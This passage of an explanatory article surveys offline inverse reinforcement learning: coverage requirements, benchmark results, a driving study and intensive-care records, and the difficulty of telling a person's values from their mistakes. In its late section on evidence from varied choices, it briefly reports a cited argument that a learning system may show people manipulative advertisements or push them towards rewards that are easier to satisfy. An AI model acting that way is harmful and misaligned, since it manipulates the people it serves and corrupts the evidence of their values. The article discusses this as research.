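transitions, times constants, are enough if every pair in $\Omega$ has its share. The log-likelihood of the fitted reward is then within $\epsilon$ of the highest possible. With 1,000 pairs in 1,000 states, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, the formula gives about $10^{10}$ transitions before constants and logarithms. In a continuous space, $\Omega$ is infinite.

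The argument doesn't have to depend on the number of pairs. Uehara and Sun's coefficient, applied to the expert's policy, bounds the model's error on the expert's path by its error on the data. If the model class contains the true model, combining the two results would give a guarantee that depends on the size of the class instead of $|\Omega|$.

The coverage requirement is stronger than it looks. A softmax expert takes every action with positive probability, so $\Omega$ contains every state-action pair that any policy can reach. $\Omega$ is small only if the real expert never takes most actions, in which case the softmax model does not describe the expert correctly.

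In that second case, the theorem also permits a badly wrong reward. Suppose the expert never plays $b$ in $s_0$ and the learned model wrongly sends $b$ to $L$. The coverage condition can still hold, because $b$ isn't in $\Omega$. In the learned model, $b$ is worth 0.5 less than $a$ under reward D and 0.5 more than $a$ under B, so D explains the expert better. But in the real environment, $b$ is the better choice under D. A penalty of more than 0.5 on $b$ would let B explain the expert's choice too, but it wouldn't exclude D. The theorem compares the fitted reward only with the best fit in the learned model, which may not be the expert's true reward.

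Zeng and colleagues gave each method 5,000 expert demonstrations, plus transition data of varying quality for the methods that use it. The table shows average returns over six runs. ValueDICE is an imitation method that learns no reward.

| Transition data | Robot | Behavioural cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Offline ML-IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Hopper | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 2,453 | 3,512 |
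| | Half-Cheetah | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 7,641 | 12,175 |
| | Walker2d | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 3,989 | 5,384 |
| Medium and expert | Hopper | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,347 | 3,512 |
| | Half-Cheetah | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 11,231 | 12,175 |
| | Walker2d | 2,329 | 3,191 | 960 | 4,201 | 5,384 |

Offline ML-IRL performed best in six of the nine settings Zeng and colleagues tested. It came closest to the expert when the transition data included expert behaviour, as the coverage argument would predict. They describe the gap in the other three settings as small, but on Hopper with medium data it scored below all three alternatives, and about 20% below the best of them.

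CLARE did far worse on Half-Cheetah here than the 4,889 that Yue and colleagues reported with equal amounts of expert and medium data. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to CLARE matching the behaviour in the whole dataset when expert data are scarce. This could happen through CLARE's weights, which in the version for continuous states remove each expert pair that the model is uncertain about and spread its share over all the well-modelled pairs. If most of the data come from a mediocre policy, the model will probably be least certain about the expert's part of the space. Removing 60% of the expert's pairs would then shift 60% of the target to mostly mediocre behaviour.

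### What carries over to the trained networks

In the experiments, neural networks represent the environment, policy and reward, and most of the theorems no longer apply. CLARE's bound uses the true model error for each state-action pair, which is unknown in practice, so Yue and colleagues replace it with the variance that an ensemble of networks predicts for the next state, and set the cutoff by hand. They also treat every recorded pair as unique and add a term that keeps the policy near the data, which they say lacks theoretical guarantees.

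Zeng and colleagues give the same variance as their example of a penalty. It measures how random the networks predict the next state to be, which isn't the same as how little data they were trained on. An untried action with a predictable outcome could receive a small penalty even if the networks' prediction is wrong.

Their convergence theorem covers nonlinear rewards. If the estimated Q-values are accurate for every state and action, the algorithm approaches a point where small changes in the reward parameters no longer improve the substitute objective. Such a point is guaranteed to be the best solution only if the reward is linear in known features. The experiments use a three-layer network, so there is no proof that the trained network's reward fits the expert as well as possible, even within the learned model.

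The benchmarks don't fill this gap, because they score the final policy by its return under the simulator's own reward. A policy that copies the expert well gets a high score whatever reward produced it. Both papers also tested the learned reward separately. Yue and colleagues trained an agent in the real simulator on CLARE's reward, and it learned well. Zeng and colleagues used a reward learned from one dataset to label another, and offline reinforcement learning on the labelled data did about as well as before. Neither test changed the physics, so neither can distinguish the expert's reward from one that differs from it only by potential-based shaping.

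### Work since 2025

The clearest recent progress on rewards keeps the softmax assumption and fixes the ambiguity with an anchor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reduces the problem to two standard learning tasks. The first is to predict the expert's action from the state, which gives an estimate of $\log\pi(a|s)$. The second is to solve

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[Q(s',a')],$$

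where $a'$ follows a reference policy $\mu$ whose average reward in each state is assumed to be $g(s)$. The reward is then $Q(s,a)$ minus its average under $\mu$, plus $g(s)$. Any classifier and any method for estimating Q-functions will do, and the actions can be continuous.

The error bound adds up the errors of the two steps, so it applies to neural networks to the extent that those errors are small. The analysis of the second step assumes approximate Bellman completeness, meaning that one round of the calculation turns any function the network can represent into one it can nearly represent. Uehara and Sun point out that enlarging the function class can break this property. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), it often isn't enough for the class to contain the right answer.

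Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend this approach to quantify statistical uncertainty. Their estimates converge at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate and are approximately normal, even when flexible machine learning methods estimate the components, so an analyst can compute confidence intervals. The intervals account for sampling error in quantities such as a policy's value under the anchored reward, but not for error from a wrong anchor or choice model.

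There are fewer guarantees without the softmax assumption. Kim and colleagues train networks for the reward and value function in their method for imperfect experts, but don't analyze whether the training converges. In *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) match any expert's performance to within $\epsilon$ using on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ recorded state-action pairs when every policy's Q-function is linear in known features. Without linearity, they need on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$. Their guarantee is for a policy and doesn't identify a reward.

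## What can be inferred about people's values from records of their choices?

Researchers can check the reward they infer for a simulated robot against the one its programmers wrote, but they have no known reward to check against for people. The most direct test of the offline theory on human behaviour seems to be a small driving study that Lazzati and colleagues ran to illustrate PIRLO, their method for certifying and excluding rewards.

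### Ten drivers and three rewards

Ten people drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each recording lasts 400 steps, or 40 seconds, and at every step the driver could move left, move right or carry on. Other researchers had collected the recordings, which describe each step with 25 features, mostly the speeds and positions of the driver's car and the cars nearby. Lazzati and colleagues reduced these features to 80 states. Each state combines one of five speed levels with four yes-or-no facts: whether the space to the left, to the right and ahead is free, and whether the car is changing lane.

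They treated each driver in turn as the expert and pooled all ten drivers' recordings as the behaviour policy's data. If one driver chose not to change lanes, the data could therefore still show where that would have led, because another driver had done it. They wrote three rewards by hand and tested each on every driver.

| Reward | Certified | Undecided | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for whatever this driver did | 10 drivers | 0 | 0 |
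| Safe driving: penalties for a blocked right lane, a car in front, and changing lane | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Safe driving reversed | 0 | 0 | 10 |

PIRLO certified only the reward that contains no information beyond the driver's own actions. It rejected the absurd, reversed reward for every driver, but a single step of driving may account for that. If the reversed reward favors the act of changing lane, then any driver who went straight at the last step, when there is no future to consider, chose the worse action. PIRLO could therefore exclude it without any information about traffic.

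The six undecided verdicts on safe driving are what we would expect from this much data. The pool has 500 recordings, 50 from each driver. Suppose that at a given step these cover 20 different states, and half of the recordings show a driver carrying on straight in the same state. If PIRLO treats each step separately, as its theory does, then at 95% confidence it has to allow for about 41% of the probability for that state and action going to next states other than those recorded. Recordings of a lane change don't narrow the possibilities at all until there are about 25 from the same state at the same step, and most of the recorded actions are not lane changes. Lazzati and colleagues don't say which of the six verdicts would stay undecided with unlimited data.

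The four exclusions are harder to interpret. The researchers who made the recordings had already grouped the drivers by their apparent aims. All four excluded drivers came from groups that tended to keep right, and the researchers thought three of them drove best, so it seems unlikely that those three didn't care about safe driving.

One possible reason is the reward. Lazzati and colleagues describe its first penalty as applying when the right lane is *not* free, whereas the earlier researchers penalised drivers who could move right and hadn't. They do say that their reward isn't exactly the same as the earlier one, but if their description is accurate, it penalises people for doing what good drivers do. Another possible reason is that the recordings stop after 40 seconds. If a driver pulls out to overtake in the last second, the lane change is penalised but the benefit is not recorded, so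 the manoeuvre looks like a mistake.

Lazzati and colleagues give two caveats. The first is that merging the 25 features into 80 states made the drivers look more random. A driver may change lane because a car is closing fast from behind, but the 80 states don't include that car, so drivers in the same state sometimes change lane and sometimes don't. PIRLO treats one recorded action per state and step as the expert's choice, so when a driver took different actions in the same state, the result can depend on which action PIRLO uses.

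The second caveat is that Lazzati and colleagues deleted cases from the pooled data in which drivers took the expert's action but ended up in a state missing from the expert's own recordings. Merging states had also produced more of these contradictions between the datasets. If they had kept these cases, PIRLO would not have certified even the reward for copying the expert. That reward is zero in states the expert never reached, so a chance of drifting into one makes the expert's own path look risky.

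The study shows that the test runs on human data and produces sensible results on easy questions, but it doesn't establish anything about what these ten people value.

### What an intensive-care record leaves out

Clinical records are a harder case with more at stake. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to problems including sepsis, mechanical ventilation and sedation, according to *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026). Nobody can safely try new treatments on patients to see what happens, so the learned policy depends heavily on the reward, which the records don't contain. Yu, Liu and Zhao therefore inferred the reward from treatment histories they describe as "presumably optimal" in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (2019), an early study of when to take patients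 off a ventilator and how much sedative to give.

Suppose a patient could come off the ventilator today or tomorrow, and the clinicians value recovery at 1 and an extra day off the ventilator at 0.2, because being on one is miserable. Of such patients, 90% recover if the clinicians wait until tomorrow and 60% recover if they remove the tube today. Waiting is worth 0.9 and removing the tube today is worth $0.2+0.6=0.8$, so they wait.

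Now suppose that every clinician waits. No patient of this kind in the record came off early, so the observer can't tell whether early removal would have led to recovery in 60% of cases or 80%. The clinicians' true reward fits if the figure is at most 70%, but not if it is higher. As with any expert-only record, the observer can't certify a reward that is immediately higher for the declined action, so they can't certify that the clinicians gave up anything by waiting.

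A little evidence on the alternative would settle the matter. If 65 such patients had come off early and 60% of them had recovered, the observer could be 95% confident that the true recovery rate is below 70%.

Published work on records of people's choices includes little discussion of evidence about the options they didn't choose. The methods overview in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* lists what inverse reinforcement learning needs from clinical data: near-optimal decisions, a coherent reward behind them, and "sufficient coverage of expert decisions". Taken literally, the last requirement is about the treatments clinicians chose, which are easier to cover than the ones they didn't choose, where the evidence is missing.

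Researchers have worried more about the first requirement. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* warns that the recorded decisions may not have been optimal. According to *Smart Imitator*, early imitation methods copied everything clinicians did, and later ones copied only the actions that led to good outcomes, which still assumes that those actions were optimal.

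Selecting records by outcome can also mislead the observer. Suppose that some patients did come off early and the observer keeps only the records of patients who recovered. This removes the evidence of why waiting was better. If the observer estimates transitions from the remaining records, both choices seem to lead to recovery every time. Under the clinicians' actual reward, waiting then appears to be worth 1 and removing the tube 1.2, so the observer rejects that reward.

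*Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) studies treatment decisions for intensive-care patients with low blood pressure or sepsis. It learns a reward that represents the clinicians' consensus, then uses it to find and remove decisions where most clinicians would agree that a better treatment was available. After pruning, the new treatment policies earned more reward for all the patients with low blood pressure. Among patients with sepsis, Black patients gained significantly more than White patients.

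The sepsis result may mean that Black patients had received care that was further from the consensus. That would be an important finding, and reward-based audits might be useful for detecting such differences. But the method judges clinicians' decisions using a reward learned from those same decisions, and a higher learned reward does not necessarily mean better survival. If clinicians treated some patients differently for a reason missing from the record, pruning would count those differences as errors too.

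Pruning also reduces coverage, because departures from the consensus are the only evidence in a record about where other treatments lead. In the ventilator example, if the observer deletes the early removals as mistakes and then estimates transitions from the remaining data, the clinicians' reward again cannot be determined. An observer could avoid this by deleting the unusual decisions when estimating what the expert wants and keeping them when estimating the effects of treatments.

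Even a record with plenty of early removals can mislead. Clinicians see things that nobody enters in the chart, and they may remove the tube early only from patients who look strong. If those patients recover 85% of the time and the observer can't distinguish them from the others, early removal seems to be worth $0.2+0.85=1.05$ for everyone, and waiting 0.9. When the clinicians wait, the observer concludes either that they don't mind the ventilator or that they are bad at their jobs. As with the drivers, the recorded states are too coarse, and more records of the same kind don't help because they all lack the same information.

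### Three reasons for an option nobody took

The analysis so far treats every option the expert didn't choose as one they considered and rejected. In real records, some of those options may not have been available. The hospital may have had no free machine, the drug may have been out of stock, or the patient may have refused.

In the two-step example, PIRLO excludes reward C, which assigns 2 to $b$ in $s_0$, regardless of where $b$ leads. However, if $b$ was unavailable, C is consistent with the expert's behavior, since the expert would have preferred $b$ under C but could not play it. The exclusion is therefore only as certain as the observer's list of available actions.

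An observer who isn't sure of that list can treat it like uncertainty about the environment. Adding an action can't lower the best possible return, so it can't enlarge the feasible set. The observer should therefore certify a reward as feasible only if it passes under the longest plausible list, and exclude it only if it fails under the shortest. In the example, if $b$ may have been locked, only rewards that fail with $a$ as the sole option in $s_0$ can be ruled out, namely those with $r_2(L,b)>r_2(L,a)$. This widens the gap between the bounds, and the gap may be large for a hospital record that doesn't note what was in stock.

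The third possibility is that the option was available but the person never thought of it. For inferring values, this is the same as the option being unavailable, because the person didn't turn anything down. The difference matters when the inferred reward is used for planning, because the agent will consider every action, including those that never occurred to the person, and the record gives the least information about those.

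A person may also have considered the option but been wrong about it. Suppose the expert believes that $b$ leads from $s_0$ to $L$, when it leads to $R$. With reward B, they would expect 1.5 from $b$ and 1 from $a$, so they would play $b$. With reward D, they would expect only 0.5 from $b$, so they would play $a$. The recordings show $a$. An observer who knows where $b$ leads, and assumes that the expert knows it too, certifies B and excludes D, which is the wrong way round. Full coverage doesn't prevent this error. The observer needs to know what the expert believed about the environment, and the inequalities in the earlier sections should use those beliefs in place of the true transition probabilities.

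### Values and mistakes

False beliefs are one of many reasons people choose suboptimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also mention loss aversion, inconsistency over time, forgetfulness and limited planning. These errors are systematic, so they don't average out with more data. Armstrong and Mindermann ask how much an observer could learn about a person's reward without assuming anything about how rational the person is.

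Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) remove the coverage problem by assuming the observer knows the person's entire policy, in every state, as well as the environment. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward and the planner $p$ is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. A planner can be perfectly rational, slightly biased or highly irrational. The pair is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

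"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) first proves that every reward is compatible with every policy. A planner maps rewards to policies, and one possible planner outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives, so pairing it with any $R$ produces $\pi$. An observer who allows all planners therefore learns nothing about the reward from the policy. The paper also cites a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an agent then does on the person's behalf, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

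Nobody takes the planner that ignores its input seriously, and the natural response is to prefer simple explanations. The main result of the paper is that simplicity doesn't help. Measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any compatible pair yields the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three silly pairs are almost as simple as the policy, because a few lines of code can build each of them from it:

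- the planner that always outputs $\pi$, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the *lowest* immediate reward, with the second pair's reward multiplied by −1

The second of these is familiar. It uses the reward for copying the driver, the only one that PIRLO certified on the highway.

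Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't determine the reward's sign. If $(p,R)$ is compatible, so is the pair made of $-R$ and a planner that reverses its reward before applying $p$, which adds only two minus signs. In the softmax model, for example, the reward can be reversed and the noise scale $\lambda$ made negative, so that the expert prefers actions that are worse under the new reward. Every Q-value and state value then changes sign, but the ratio $Q/\lambda$ and therefore every choice probability stay the same. Because this holds in every environment, no number of environments can distinguish reward B from its reverse, although watching the expert after the corridors were swapped could distinguish B from E. The earlier analyses ruled out the reverse by assuming that $\lambda$ is positive. Likewise, PIRLO's exclusion of reversed safe driving depends on the assumption that drivers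 try to do well by their own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would endorse as a true description of a person is much more complex than the silly ones. It has to specify the person's biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle disputed questions about what is rational. They present this part of their argument as a conjecture, and it is the part critics have disputed.

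One objection to the argument that simplicity can't separate a person's reward from their planner is that the same reasoning would apply to physics. Someone could describe the history of the universe with "laws" that list everything that happens and need no initial conditions. Simplicity then couldn't separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions, yet physicists seem able to separate them. The objection is strongest if people really do run something like a planner on something like a reward. The shortest program for their behaviour might then contain both, and implausible planner-reward pairs would have to contain them too, plus the steps that disguise them. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely.

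Critics usually answer that the simplest way to predict human behaviour probably has nothing to do with planners and rewards. This seems right to me as psychology, but a record of choices can't confirm or refute it. No one can compute the shortest program that predicts the behaviour, so even if the critics are right in principle, their answer doesn't help an analyst with a hospital database.

### What to add to a record

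Observation alone can't separate a person's values from their mistakes, so the observer also has to make assumptions. People judge each other's aims and errors every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, plus enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's values. The methods in earlier sections already make some, such as optimality, a positive noise scale, and the weaker assumption of a declared limit on an imperfect expert's shortfall.

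Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls when Bob bets as if his were stronger. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that she will. These opposite aims lead to the same call. We could tell them apart by seeing whether she was calculating from the cards or reading Bob's manner, provided that we understood her reasoning correctly.

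Clinicians sometimes write down their reasoning. A note that the team considered early removal but rejected it because the patient was too weak shows that the option was available, that the team thought of it, and what they expected to happen. A note that the patient refused shows that the clinicians didn't make the choice.

Other additions help with different gaps. The table applies some of them to the two-step example, where the expert's true reward is B and $b$ really leads to $R$. It assumes that the expert is optimal, knows the environment and answers questions truthfully.

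| Evidence | B (true) | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's recordings only | Undecided | Undecided | Certified |
| Also, somebody tries $b$ and reaches $R$ | Certified | Excluded | Certified |
| Instead, the expert says they prefer their own route to playing $b$ and then the best action in $R$ | Undecided | Excluded | Certified |
| Instead, the expert says they would rather be in $L$ than in $R$ | Undecided | Excluded | Excluded |

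The second row covers both varied behaviour and known dynamics, because a floor plan would be as useful here as a recording. Neither kind of information distinguishes B from E, which differ on whether $L$ or $R$ is the better place to be.

For medical records, varied behaviour could come from hospitals with different habits, but pooling their records requires the same recorded state to mean the same thing at every hospital. The highway data show what happens when it doesn't. Where a randomised trial exists, it is better evidence because it shows what a treatment does to patients whom clinicians would normally treat otherwise. Chance decides who receives the treatment, so bedside judgements missing from the chart can't distort the comparison. The trial supplies the transition probabilities the observer needs to interpret clinicians' choices, though it provides no information about anybody's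 values.

Variety in a record of choices is less useful if the system learning from the record produced that variety. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they like what they bought. They also show that a system trying to maximise an uncertain human reward may gain by pushing people towards a reward that is easier to satisfy. The resulting record would have wide coverage, but the choices in it would be misleading evidence of people's values.

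Stated preferences have an advantage over both kinds of evidence about the environment. A comparison of two complete routes gives an inequality between two sums of rewards, with no transition probabilities. The comparison in the third row therefore excludes D without anyone knowing where $b$ leads. The question in the last row goes further because it is about the states themselves, apart from how the expert would reach them. That one question provides some of the information we would get from watching the expert in a second environment.

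In the ventilator example, an observer could ask clinicians how large a drop in the chance of recovery they would accept to spare a patient a day on the machine. An answer of 20 percentage points directly gives the value of 0.2, which cannot be inferred from records in which everyone waits.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses a related idea, learning from comparisons between patients' treatment histories that it draws from clinical narratives. This relaxes the assumption that every recorded decision was a good one. These comparisons don't cover treatments that nobody received, so learning preferences about those requires asking hypothetical questions.

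The weakness of stated preferences is that they aren't stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In the ventilator example, the clinicians' reward fits only if a day off the machine is worth at most 0.3, given recovery rates of 90% and 60%. If their answers vary between 0.15 and 0.25, the reward fits throughout that range, but if they vary between 0.2 and 0.4, whether it fits depends on which answer is used. An observer can test for this instability by asking the same clinicians twice, with the questions in a different order.
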